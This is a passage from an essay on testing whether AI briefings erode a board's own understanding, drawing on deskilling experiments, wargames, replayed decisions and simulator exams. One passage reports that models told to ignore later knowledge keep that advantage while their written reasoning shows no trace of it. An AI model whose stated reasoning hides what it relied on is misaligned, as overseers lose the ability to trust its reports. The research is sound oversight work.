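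In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) measured effort as well as ability in three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, some with a GPT-5 assistant that had access to the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. Wrong answers carried no penalty, so they treated skipping a problem as a sign of giving up. The second experiment added a pretest, and the third used reading comprehension.

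| Experiment | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

Every difference except the 10% against 7% was statistically significant.

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by asking it for the answers. This removed 26% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it. When the second experiment used an unaided pretest to exclude people instead, the gap between the two groups shrank from 17 points to 6.

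Skipping explains only part of the gap. In the reading experiment, people who had used AI solved about 83% of the questions they attempted, compared with 90% for the others. Some of the AI users may have attempted questions with little effort, which the skip rate would not include.

Participants had the AI for less than 15 minutes, which is too short a time to forget fractions, so missed practice and reduced effort are more likely explanations than lost skill. Liu and colleagues suggest that getting answers in seconds changes people's sense of how long a task should take, which makes working without the AI feel harder. They tested people immediately afterward, so the effect might disappear within hours or build up over months of daily use.

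### Finishing the work without learning from it

Shen and Tamkin studied how AI assistance affects learning a new skill. They gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks that required Trio, a software library new to all of them. Half could use an assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the work. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

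The gap was largest on questions about finding faults in code. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to the errors that people without AI ran into and had to fix themselves. Similarly, a board member who builds a case from the source documents has to resolve contradictions that a finished briefing may not show.

*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for four weeks as they judged whether news items were real or fake. In sessions at weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged four items alone, discussed them with an AI that argued for the right answer, and then judged new items alone. The AI raised accuracy on the discussed items by about 21 percentage points. But accuracy on the new items was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, mostly because participants missed more fakes.

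This shows that the conversations did not teach people to recognise fakes, but it is weaker evidence that the AI made them worse at it. Scores on the judgements at the start of each session, before fatigue or recent AI use could interfere, fell by only 6.8 points, which was not statistically significant. Rani and colleagues think people partly recovered between sessions. Everyone in the study used the AI, so we can't tell how much people without it would have declined over the same three sessions. Of the 105 people recruited, 38 dropped out or failed attention checks.

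### How people use the AI

In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who said they had mostly asked the AI for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% solved by people who never had access to it. Participants chose how to use the AI, so this comparison can't show that hints are harmless. People who had access but didn't use it solved 89%. The AI can't explain why they did better than people who never had access, so they must have differed in some other way, such as motivation.

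The same caution applies to the patterns that Shen and Tamkin found in their screen recordings:

| How programmers used the AI | People | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% |
| Left all the code to the AI | 4 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then left the code to the AI | 4 | 35% |
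| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% |

The differences between the groups are large, but the groups are very small. Anyone who checked only whether the AI wrote the code would see almost no difference between the top and fourth rows.

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) varied the price of AI help to influence how much people used it. They gave 124 people logic puzzles about putting six objects in order. For 20 minutes in the middle of the session, some participants could pay points for a simulated AI to reveal where one object belonged. From the first unaided phase to the last, people without AI improved by 1.95 correct objects per minute, those with expensive help by 1.66 and those with cheap help by 1.32. The improvement with cheap help was therefore about 0.63 objects per minute smaller than without AI, although the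 evidence for that difference is weak (p < 0.10 on a one-sided test).

Wu and colleagues found that people who worked alone for longer before asking for help tended to improve more. After accounting for this time and for initial ability, the number of requests made no detectable difference. They also found that people's results with AI were too high to be an accurate estimate of how well they would do without it. So if a board's decisions improve every year with AI, that does not show that its members are improving.

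*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that how people use an assistant matters, because the intervention was randomly assigned. In the study, 704 people practised fractions, most of them with an assistant that gave complete answers only on request. After each problem, some participants received a short note on how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to watch for in their own understanding. Others earned fewer points when they asked for more help.

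The notes roughly halved the odds that someone would ask for a complete answer. They also raised the odds of solving a later problem alone by about 50%, though this result only just reached statistical significance. The points system improved neither outcome, but it made people consult the assistant on fewer problems.

People who had the assistant without notes or the points system solved 62% of the final problems, not significantly different from the 65% solved by people without the assistant. Fewer than 40% of this group ever requested a complete answer, and Maier and colleagues suspect that having to ask discouraged many people. Adding only the notes brought the average to 67%, about the same as for people who never had AI, so the notes seem to have prevented harm without adding much skill.

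Other research has found gains. Maier and colleagues cite work showing that AI tutors that followed good teaching practice outperformed active learning in class. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews, covering 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved pupils' problem-solving. They add that a calculator leaves the reasoning to the pupil, whereas an AI can write the whole argument. A board that wants the benefits could have its AI assistant ask each member what she thinks the case depends on before showing her an answer.

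### A theory about managers

Nobody appears to have run a withdrawal test on executives or directors making strategic decisions. The closest work is theoretical. According to the University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026), Lindebaum and colleagues argue that managers develop practical wisdom through experience, reflection and dealing with other people, and gradually lose it if they hand too much of their thinking to AI. The researchers call this "epistemic de-skilling" and expect it mostly when managers are under intense time pressure.

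Lindebaum and colleagues also expect the opposite when managers know they will have to justify their decisions. AI often explains its answers poorly, and an accountable manager has to fill in the gaps herself. Both predictions are plausible, but Lindebaum and colleagues did not measure any manager's judgement. A withdrawal test could check both predictions. Researchers would randomly give managers tight or generous deadlines, tell half of each group that they must later defend their decisions, and compare how their unaided scores change.

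### Retesting people whose job keeps changing

The subjects a board deals with change over time, unlike fractions, which are the same every year. A member tested on resellers in January may face questions about autonomous agents in July, and a lower score may simply mean that the new questions are harder. The tester can check by having people outside the board take both sets in the same week. If they average 65 on the old questions and 60 on the new ones, the new set is about 5 points harder, and the tester can add 5 points to the July scores.

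The AI can also change during the test. If the company replaces its system in the fourth month of a six-month test, the result is an average over two systems, one of which the board no longer uses. A more accurate system might also give members less reason to check its work. The tester should record the date of each change and, if possible, add an unaided test at that point.

A board's average score can change when members leave, even if no one's understanding has changed. Suppose nine members average 70, and one who scored 94 retires. If her replacement scores 58 and the other eight score the same as before, the average falls to 66. The tester should therefore report the average for the whole board and, separately, the change among members who took both tests.

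Practice can raise test scores. In Wu and colleagues' study, people who never used the AI improved by 90% in about an hour, just from solving puzzles. A director who takes a similar exam every six months may learn what examiners like to hear, and her score can rise while her understanding declines. The comparison group must take the same number of tests, so that practice raises both groups' scores. Including a few similar people who are taking the test for the first time also helps.

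A board may refuse to let half its members work without AI for six months. The tester could instead randomise topics, so that each member uses AI briefings for some and prepares for the others from source documents. A member's test score might then fall from 70 to 62 on the AI topics and rise from 70 to 74 on the rest. The 12-point difference would underestimate the harm if using AI on some topics also makes people try less hard on the others.

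More than two tests are needed to check Lin and colleagues' claim that oversight collapses at a threshold. Between two tests, a fall from 70 to 62 looks the same whether it was steady or sudden. Scores of 70, 70, 69 and 62 at six-month intervals would fit a sudden drop better than a steady decline, although the single low score could also be due to chance.

### One member's understanding and the institution's

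A company's understanding of its decisions depends on what each member knows, but also on its staff, its records and how its members question one another. This understanding can decline even if every member's individual score stays the same.

Suppose the answer key has 20 items. When the board's nine members prepared from different sources, each could explain 12 items, and together they covered 19. After two years of reading the same AI briefings, each can still explain 12, but they are mostly the same 12, so together the members cover only 13. This loss can't be detected from individual scores, so the tester has to count the items that at least one member can explain, before and after.

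Conversely, every voting member's score may fall while the company keeps the knowledge, because it still has experienced analysts and a good archive from which it could rebuild any briefing in a week.

To test the company as a whole, the tester can take AI away from everyone for one exercise. Staff have a week to write a briefing from the source documents for a simulated decision. The board then questions them and decides, and independent experts mark the briefing and the discussion against the answer key. Repeating this each year with new cases would show whether the company can still do the work, but not whether AI caused any decline, because there is no second company to compare it with.

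The tester should also include junior staff. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes using existing abilities from forming new ones, and argues that current data on AI use reveal much more about how people use the abilities they have. Directors who trained before AI could score 70 for years while the analysts who will replace them never learn to build a case alone. Testing each intake of analysts after two years in the job would reveal this. If one intake averages 55 and a later one 40, the company has a problem that its directors' scores won't show until those analysts join the board.

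## Which measures work when real decisions are rare

A board that makes four release decisions a year can learn very little about its reliability from their outcomes. If its failure rate is f, the chance of four successes in a row is (1 − f)⁴, which stays above 5% until f reaches 53%. At 95% confidence, a year without mistakes is compatible with a board that gets half of its decisions wrong. After three such years, or twelve decisions, the upper limit on the failure rate is still 22%. The board would need 59 successes in a row, which would take nearly fifteen years, to bring that limit below 5%.

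A tester who can't wait that long needs other data. It can come from the claims in each briefing, which far outnumber the votes, or from decisions with no real consequences.

### How many tests it takes to find a failure

The same reasoning tells a tester how many tests to plan. If each test has a chance f of revealing a failure, the chance that n tests reveal none is (1 − f)ⁿ. To see at least one failure with probability P, the tester needs this to be no larger than 1 − P, which gives:

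n = ln(1 − P) ÷ ln(1 − f), rounded up

Bodkin and colleagues calculate the number of comprehension audits an AI company needs in this way. If a quarter of the company's projects would fail an audit, a 99% chance of finding at least one failure takes ln(0.01) ÷ ln(0.75) = 16.01 audits, so 17. Their figures for three failure rates are:

| Share of projects that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
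|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

Bodkin and colleagues consider 17 audits a quarter modest for a company that constantly produces new research. A board that tested every decision it made would need more than four years to reach 17, and more than 22 years to reach 90.

The figures assume that auditors choose projects at random and that failures are independent. Auditors who start with the work that looks least understood will find a failure sooner, and Bodkin and colleagues expect auditors to rely on such cues when failures are rare. But these targeted audits can't show how common failure is, so auditors should still choose some projects at random.

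The figures also hold only if the test is perfect. If an audit detects only 70% of real gaps, a true failure rate of 25% appears as 17.5%, and the number of audits needed rises from 17 to 24. False alarms matter even more. If audits wrongly fail 5% of teams that understand their work, 17 audits have a 58% chance of producing at least one failure at a company where every team does. A single failure is a good reason to look more closely, which is how Bodkin and colleagues use it, but it is weak evidence about the whole company.

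### Why 40 claims are worth about eight

A member's 40 judgements on one briefing are not independent. If she is tired that evening, or happens to know a lot about hospitals, most of her answers will be worse or better together. When the average correlation between answers is ρ, the effective size of a sample of m answers is:

m ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ) = 40 ÷ (1 + 39 × 0.1) = 8.2

At a correlation of 0.1, her 40 answers give about as much information about how she reads briefings as eight independent answers would. If she gets 30 of them right, the margin of error on that 75% is about 30 percentage points either way, rather than the 13 points that treating the answers as independent would give. A longer briefing hardly helps, because at this correlation the effective number of independent answers can never exceed ten. Spreading the 40 claims over four briefings works much better, raising the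 effective number to about 21 if a bad evening affects only one briefing.

The correlation of 0.1 is an illustration, and nobody has measured the real one for boards. At 0.02, the 40 claims would be worth 22 independent ones, and at 0.3 only three. A tester can estimate the correlation after a few briefings. Testing the other eight members also adds information, though again less than it seems, because a confusing briefing lowers everybody's score.

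All this applies to how she reads briefings in general. If the question is only how well she read this one, all 40 answers count in full.

### Simulated decisions

A simulated decision takes an afternoon, and nobody is harmed if the board gets it wrong. The tester can mislead the members, change the facts and repeat the exercise with other people. National security experts have long used such exercises, called wargames.

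In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) put 214 people from government, the military, the intelligence services and universities into 48 teams. Each team advised the US president in a fictional crisis with China near the Taiwan Strait. The teams chose from 21 possible actions over two moves, and the designers made sure that no choice, including doing nothing, was best.

Since there was no right answer, the researchers compared teams that had received different facts. In the first move, they randomly varied whether the briefing described a new AI-enabled weapon as having higher or lower accuracy and its crew as well or poorly trained. In the second, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, regardless of what the team had advised. China wanted to escalate in some teams' briefings and to keep the status quo in others. The teams' choices depended on what China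 wanted, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect.

A tester can use the same method to find out whether a fact influences a decision that has no right answer. Half of a large pool of directors could read that hospitals can trace every user of the medical model, and the other half that they can't. If both halves vote to release the model equally often, the fact probably isn't influencing their decision. But a small test can miss a real effect. With about 24 teams on each side, the wargame could reliably detect only differences of roughly 40 percentage points. The teams may also have had a good reason to disregard the weapon's accuracy, so a tester should ask them about it.

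In this game, a team's first choice did not change the second situation. This keeps the teams comparable, but they never have to deal with the consequences of their choices, which is a large part of strategy. One alternative is an open-ended game in which an AI plays the other parties. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a CIA project in which people play alongside or against AI characters. For the board, an AI could play a sceptical regulator, preferably a different AI from the one that wrote the briefing.

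A wargame shows what people choose, but not what would have happened if they had chosen differently. Analysts often draw lessons from the past by judging how history would have gone if someone had acted differently. *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)*, about a programme of the same name run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, notes that there was little research on how accurate such judgements are. Nobody can rerun history, so IARPA had hundreds of people predict outcomes in complex simulations.

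One of these was the strategy game Civilization V. In *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting and took part in FOCUS, explains that the game was chosen because, like the real world, it is complex, early events shape later ones and chance plays a part. Researchers can also check what would have happened otherwise, which they can't do in the real world.

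Lee, Merrill and Karger (2026) do this in *ForecastBench-Sim* with Freeciv, a similar game. They stop a game at turn 60 and give forecasters a report on it, with tables, histories and maps. To get definite answers to "what if" questions, they copy the saved game, change one thing, such as a country's form of government, and let the changed version run on. Some questions cover only facts in the report, which separates people who misread it from people who reason badly about it.

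Lee and colleagues also suggest running the same world many times with different random numbers, which would help separate skill from luck. Suppose a staged release goes well in 80 of 100 runs and an immediate one in 60. A board that chose the staged release made the better decision, even if its own run went badly.

Causal maps are hard to mark because good experts draw different ones. Simulated worlds could also help with this, because their builders write the causes and so know the true map. Graziul, Belikov and colleagues took part in a US defence research programme that built four simulated societies with hidden causes and set teams to study them (*Does big data serve policy?*, 2022).

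There is little evidence that these results carry over to real decisions. Tetlock calls it a "leap of faith" to assume that people who reason well about a simulated world will reason better about the actual one. He also warns that Civilization has its own logic, so real-world knowledge can mislead a player. Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.43 between 30 AI models' rankings in Freeciv and their rankings on a real-world forecasting benchmark. That is encouraging but modest, and it may only mean that more capable models do better at both. Their human pilot had ten participants, whose combined forecasts were about as good as giving every possible answer equal probability. There is no real crisis to compare the wargame with.

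For a board, I would use an invented case about a medical model rather than a game about ancient empires. The case draws on what members know about hospitals, regulators and attackers, although nobody can check what would have happened if they had decided differently. Games are better suited to research on whether AI advice changes how people reason about causes.

### Replayed decisions

In a replayed decision, members receive the documents that other people had when they made a real decision, and make that decision themselves. The case has all the complications of a real one, and the documents already exist. However, anyone who knows the outcome will judge the case differently.

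PSNet, a patient safety site, summarises three experiments in which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed that people who learn an outcome come to see it as having been almost inevitable. Fischhoff called this "creeping determinism". *Hindsight bias* describes a later experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski, based on a legal case about a city that had decided not to pay someone to watch a drawbridge. They asked people whether the risk of a flood had been high enough to require precautions. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 24% thought so, compared with 57% of those who also knew that a flood had followed.

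The average effect of hindsight is smaller. *The hindsight bias* (Christensen-Szalanski and Willham, 1991) combined the earlier studies and found a correlation of only 0.17 between knowing the outcome and judging it likely. It estimated that hindsight would change the decisions of at most 7% to 27% of people, depending on the task. On a board of nine, 27% is still two or three votes. Telling people to ignore the outcome does not reliably help, so the tester has to hide it.

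To keep people from recognising a case, the tester mainly chooses little-known ones and changes the names, dates and places. Afterwards the tester asks all the members whether they recognised the case and leaves out the results of those who did. The experts who write the answer key shouldn't recognise the case either. If they know that the drawbridge flooded the town, they will put "hire a watcher" at the top of their list.

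The choice of cases can also give away the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. A forecaster who takes the test in 2025 can work out that the answer is no, because if she were still alive, nobody could mark the question until 2026. If every replayed case is a well-known disaster, members will soon learn to vote "hold". The tester should pick cases from a list of past decisions before looking at how they turned out.

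The choice of documents can also reveal the outcome. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with results limited to before December 2018, the city's virology institute came up prominently, though it became world-famous only with the pandemic. A tester who knows that one engineer's memo predicted the failure will be tempted to put it near the top of a short file. Using the complete board papers in their original order is safer.

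None of these studies compared people's performance on replayed decisions with their performance on live ones. A replay has the right documents but lacks the pressure of a live decision, since no investor is waiting and no patient will come to harm. I suspect members read more carefully but argue less freely when their names will be on the result.

### Hiding the outcome from the AI

The AI also must not know the outcome. If it learned during training how the case ended, its advice will be better than it could be on a real decision. Members who follow that advice will appear to have judged well, and they may come to trust the AI too much.

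Telling the AI to ignore everything after a certain date is only a partial remedy. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested this with nine models and 477 forecasting questions. Some of the questions had resolved before any of the models finished training, others only after all of them had. The researchers told the models to use only what people knew before January 2023. This removed 48% of the models' advantage on the older questions over the newer ones. The reduction was 91% for business questions but only 33% for politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suspect that knowledge of widely reported events is the hardest to suppress.

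The newer questions might have been harder, so the researchers also compared two models on the same questions from the last months of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered those months, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, scored 0.204. The two models did about equally well on questions that neither could have seen.

Checking the AI's reasoning for signs of later knowledge doesn't solve the problem. More than 98% of the written reasoning that the researchers checked contained no reference to later events, yet the models still had their advantage. The advantage was larger for models trained to reason at length, although their reasoning referred to later events slightly less often.

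Disguising the case works better, but not always. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a small experiment in which a model had to identify which of two scientific ideas had reinterpreted the existing evidence. It was right 87% of the time when the text named the episode, but 48%, no better than guessing, when the researchers changed every name. It still got Einstein's relativity right every time because it recognised the formula. The model was fairly small, and a stronger one would probably recognise more of the disguised episodes.

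A tester can check whether a disguise works by giving the AI several versions of a case. For legal questions, *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) compares the original text with a version that has all the case names replaced by fictitious ones and another that contains only the citation. An AI that can answer from the citation alone has already learned the case. If it does as well with fictitious names as with the original text, its answers don't depend on having learned the case. The models had learned much of the case law but did not depend on it, so recognising a case does not always spoil the test.

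*Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) goes further with Covid-19 data. Its most heavily disguised version leaves out the country and describes the level and trend of cases instead of giving the numbers. The board needs the real numbers, so a version like this is useful only for checking the AI. If the AI recommends "release" for both disguised versions but "hold" when the company's name is included, its recommendation is probably based on information it already had about the outcome.

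Some researchers avoid the problem by training models only on texts from before a certain date. *DatedGPT* (2026) offers a series of models with a different cutoff for each year. The models in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* (2026) have up to 4 billion parameters and are nearly as capable as small models from a few years ago. They are useful in economics but far weaker than any system a board would use. Even strict cutoffs let some later text through. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 that still produces the phrase "Digitized by Google".

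The safest course is to replay a decision made after the AI's release. Paleka and colleagues warn that a model may know about events after its official cutoff, and recommend using its release date as the limit. A model released in August can advise on a decision from October if the tester turns off web search and nobody has updated the model's standing instructions since.

Better still, the tester can reuse the AI's original briefing if the company kept it with the source documents. The tester can give the test to another company's board, but not to the members who voted on the original decision. The tester can also hand out the documents in date order, much as *FutureSim* (2026) does with world events for AI forecasters, and see which members revise their views when the evidence changes.

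### Examinations for emergencies that almost never happen

Nuclear operators and airline pilots also have to be ready for events that most of them will never face, so their regulators test them in simulators.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* gives detailed rules for testing crews in a simulator. Examiners watch a crew run a simulated control room while things go wrong. They often change the starting conditions so that nobody can guess what is coming, and may leave some equipment out of service whether or not it matters later. They value problems that grow slowly, such as a small leak, because these show how a crew responds as a situation worsens. Every scenario is tested beforehand.

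Each scenario contains critical tasks with a measurable standard. The NRC's example of a bad standard is "if pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch, start the pump", because an operator could wait until the pressure reached zero and still meet it. A similarly bad standard for a board would be "members consider the laboratory evidence". A better one would be "before the vote, someone asks whether the second laboratory has reported".

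The NRC bars any question without a single correct answer, which, taken literally, would rule out nearly everything a board decides. Boards can still be tested on critical tasks, the steps that any competent board would take before voting, whichever way it votes. The NRC also insists on testing knowledge separately, since operators without a solid grounding may fail in situations that no procedure covers. The same reasoning applies to boards, which face such situations most of the time.

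The best evidence on whether such tests carry over comes from pilots. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes an experiment by Casner, Geven and Williams with 18 working pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. All 18 responded correctly when emergencies came in the form they knew from training, but they often struggled or made critical errors when the same emergencies came in an unfamiliar form. According to EASA, the European aviation regulator, surprise can make people drop a well-learned procedure and do the first thing that comes to mind. In a later experiment, training with varied and unpredictable scenarios helped pilots cope with an unexpected one.

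Even these results compare one simulator session with another. Serious accidents are too rare to show whether people with higher test scores handle them better. Still, a perfect score on a familiar drill is weak evidence that someone can handle an unfamiliar problem. If the fictional board's tester leaves out the laboratory report in every exercise, members will learn to check for it.

### What each measure needs

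Some measures suit a board that makes four decisions a year much better than others. The sample sizes below are rough, and those for wrong advice and reliance assume independent observations.

| Measure | Does it need a known right answer? | How many observations? | Can it be used on a live decision? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberately wrong advice | Yes, the experts must agree that the advice is wrong | About 25 decisions with the advice and 25 without it, to detect a loss of 30 points | No | Someone acts on the advice |
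| Planted errors | Yes, for each planted error | About 100 errors for a first indication about one person | Only minor errors, with consent and a correction before the vote | It rewards proofreading |
| Unaided defence | Not for the decision, but graders need an answer key | One examination per member | Yes, before the vote | It rewards fluency |
| Appropriate reliance | Yes, for each piece of advice | About 40 disagreements where the AI is right and 40 where it is wrong, for a margin of 15 points | Partly, because some answers come only later | It covers only what experts can check |
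| Withdrawal test | Not for the decisions, but graders need an answer key | About 30 people with AI and 30 without, each tested twice | No | Something other than the AI causes the change |

### On one decision, in exercises or across several boards

The unaided defence is the only one of the five measures that works fully on a single real decision. The others estimate a rate or an average, such as how often a member follows bad advice, so they need a sample of decisions. In an unaided defence, an examiner can look for a gap in one person's understanding of one case. If a member can't say what would change her "release" to a "hold", the examiner has found a problem with that decision, regardless of what a larger sample would show. Bodkin and colleagues apply the same reasoning when they let a single critical gap stop a release.

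The result is weak evidence about her next decision, and five questions cover only part of what she should know even about this one. An unaided defence is the more practical measure, but nobody has shown that it predicts anything. The best experiments are on deliberately wrong advice. An exercise could test whether people who defend decisions well are harder to mislead, by having the same people defend one simulated decision and receive wrong advice on another. It would need about 47 people, or six boards of nine, for an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.4, and more if members of a board resemble one another.

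Deliberately wrong advice belongs only in exercises. Testers can plant errors in material for a live decision and reveal them before the vote, but a wrong recommendation is much harder to correct than a single wrong sentence. By the time the tester reveals the truth, members will have argued for the wrong option, perhaps in front of colleagues, and dropped alternatives they would otherwise have explored. If the tester failed to withdraw the advice, the whole decision would be at risk. I can't see a board agreeing to this, or a good reason why it should.

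Planted errors and measures of reliance work moderately well when real decisions are rare. Evaluators can plant minor errors in real briefings, and members can record a first judgement on every real decision with almost no extra effort.

No single board can get a reliable result from a withdrawal test in the short term. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 12 points, the average change for nine members has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the tester could miss a real fall of 8 points. Without a comparison group, the tester also couldn't tell whether AI had caused a fall.

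To learn the reason, several boards would have to pool their results. Reaching sixty people would take seven boards if each let half of its members work without AI. Members talk to one another, though, so giving AI to some whole boards and not to others would make a cleaner comparison. The correlation between members of the same board then matters in the same way as the correlation between claims. A correlation of 0.1 raises the number needed from 60 people to 108, or twelve boards. Companies will hesitate to tell competitors how well their directors understand their own decisions, so a regulator or an industry body would probably have to collect the scores and remove the names.

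## Running a test programme for one decision-making body

A board can run a useful programme even if it has nobody to pool its scores with. Suppose the fictional board makes its four release decisions in February, May, August and November, and sets aside half a day in March and another in October for exercises.

### The year's programme

The timetable is the same for each real decision:

1. Two weeks before the vote, three outside experts receive the source documents and write the answer key. Only then do they open the AI's briefing, choose ten claims that take some reasoning to judge, and work out which of them are right.
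2. Each member receives the source documents and a one-page notice of the decision, written by a person. She records her first judgement, judges the ten claims (phrased as questions) and makes three forecasts that will resolve within months.
3. The AI's briefing arrives. She reads it, judges the ten claims again and updates her forecasts.
4. Two days before the vote, an examiner takes her through the unaided defence.
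5. The experts tell the whole board about any real mistakes they found in the briefing, and the board votes.

If the experts find a mistake that could change the decision, they report it at once and the tester drops that claim from the scores. Nobody plants errors in the real briefings, because doing so needs many safeguards and allows only minor errors.

Each exercise lasts four and a half hours. Members spend 45 minutes on each of three simulated decisions, with correct advice, incorrect advice and no advice in rotation. They then have 90 minutes for a briefing that contains 40 claims, eight of them false, and leaves out two things it should mention. In the last 45 minutes, the tester reveals what was wrong. The October exercise uses new cases, and a few outsiders have compared the difficulty of these with the March ones.

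The hours below are rough planning figures:

| Work | Each member | All nine members | Outside experts and examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forms at four real decisions | 3 h | 27 h | 96 h |
| Four unaided defences | 2 h 20 min | 21 h | 48 h |
| Two exercises | 9 h | 81 h | 240 h |
| Analysis and report | none | none | 40 h |
| Total | 14 h 20 min | 129 h | 424 h |

For comparison, Bodkin and colleagues expect a pilot of 22 comprehension audits to take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, or roughly 45 auditor hours per audit. The exercises take the most work in the board's programme, because someone has to invent six cases and prepare two briefings. Several boards could share this work. A board that can't run the whole programme should drop an exercise before it drops the unaided defence.

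### Reading the results sheet

All the numbers on this sheet are invented. The margins are approximate and assume that the members' results are independent of one another.

| Measure | Invented result | How precise it is |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated decisions right without advice | 11 of 18 | |
| Right when the advice was right | 15 of 18 | The gain is 22 points, give or take about 28 |
| Right when the advice was wrong | 7 of 18 | The loss is 22 points, give or take about 32 |
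| Planted errors caught | 104 of 144 (72%) | Give or take about 12 points |
| Sound claims flagged | 58 of 576 (10%) | Give or take a few points |
| Planted omissions named | 9 of 36 (25%) | Only four different omissions |
| Unaided defences passed | 15 of 36 | Each failure is a finding about that decision |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right | 41 of 54 (76%) | Give or take about 11 points |
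| Kept a right answer when the AI was wrong | 8 of 18 (44%) | Give or take about 23 points |
| Brier score of forecasts, before and after the briefing | 0.22, then 0.20 | Only eight questions have resolved |
| Average mark on the case decided without AI, March and October | 64, then 61 | Give or take about 9 points |

The sheet doesn't show whether wrong advice harms this board's decisions or whether its unaided marks are falling. Both numbers look bad, but either could easily be due to chance. With ten independent measures that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. Before the year begins, the board should therefore choose the two or three measures it will act on.

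The clearest pattern is that members found most of the planted errors without flagging much else, but failed 21 of their 36 unaided defences. Suppose the examiner's notes show that 14 of those failures involved the Predict or Revise question. Then the members can tell when a sentence contradicts the laboratory's report, but can't say what they would do if the report changed. The low score on omissions suggests the same weakness. These members need to spend part of each meeting discussing what would reverse the decision, rather than read more carefully.

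A good defence with a poor catch rate is probably more dangerous. Members with these results understand the case as the briefing presents it but haven't compared it with the documents, so they could argue persuasively from a false premise. They may simply leave the checking to their staff. The tester can give the staff the same briefing to find out whether that trust is warranted.

Individual results need more caution. By the formula from airport screening, a member's score on the year's 16 planted errors has a reliability of only about 0.27. Suppose one member catches 13 of them but averages 4 points out of 10 in her defences, while a colleague catches 5 and averages 9. The examiner could let the first member answer in writing, in case she was nervous, and ask the second which source documents she opened.

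### Who grades, and what members agree to

The person who holds the answer key should not work for the company or the AI's supplier. She could be a university researcher or a partner at an audit firm. Before the members open the briefing, she leaves a dated copy of the key with a lawyer so that nobody can later change it to fit the answers. The key should also stay off the company's computers, because if the company's AI assistant can search shared files, it could reveal the key to a member who wasn't looking for it.

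An outside examiner conducts the defences, and a second outsider grades the anonymous transcripts separately. The AI's supplier should not grade, because a high score would help it keep the contract. The board's own staff should not grade either, because they depend on the members for their jobs. They also checked the briefing before it went out, so they have often missed the same errors as the members.

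Outsiders can have conflicts of interest too. Bodkin and colleagues point out that an external auditor may depend on the company's fees, or on its goodwill for continued access. The strongest remedy they consider is a mandatory audit by someone the company did not choose. They would also rotate auditors and exclude anyone who had contributed to the work. Without a mandate, a board could ask a regulator or its largest outside shareholder to appoint the tester for a fixed term, at a fee agreed in advance.

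Each member should give written consent before the year begins, when no particular release is at stake. The consent form should cover these points:

- The exercises will contain wrong advice and planted errors. The real briefings will not.
- The form lists everything the company logs, such as when a member opens the briefing and what she asks the AI assistant.
- Each member sees her own results. The chair sees totals without names, though on a board of nine the chair will sometimes guess.
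- The tester deletes recordings after a stated period. The company's lawyers explain whether a court could demand them before then.
- Results do not affect pay or reappointment, but a failed defence can delay a vote.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) give another reason to settle all this in advance. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, they argue that human oversight has to be deliberate, with named people trained for it, and warn that a badly designed arrangement gives people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. A member who fails her defence and cannot ask for more time is in that position.

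### Indicators between tests

The programme tests members on only a few days a year. Between tests, the company can track how long members spend reading, how many questions they ask and how often the board changes what the AI recommends. These indicators take little effort to collect but are hard to interpret. Reading time might fall from 90 minutes to 40 because members have stopped checking, or because the briefings have become clearer.

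The share of advice the board changes is just as ambiguous. Suppose the AI makes 20 recommendations in a year, counting conditions and deadlines, and the board changes none. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, there is a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) that all 20 were right and the board had nothing to correct.

Padmakumar, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Offloading Score*, propose a more ambitious indicator, which estimates how much of the work a person has handed to the AI:

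offloading score = (steps needed without AI − steps taken) ÷ steps needed without AI

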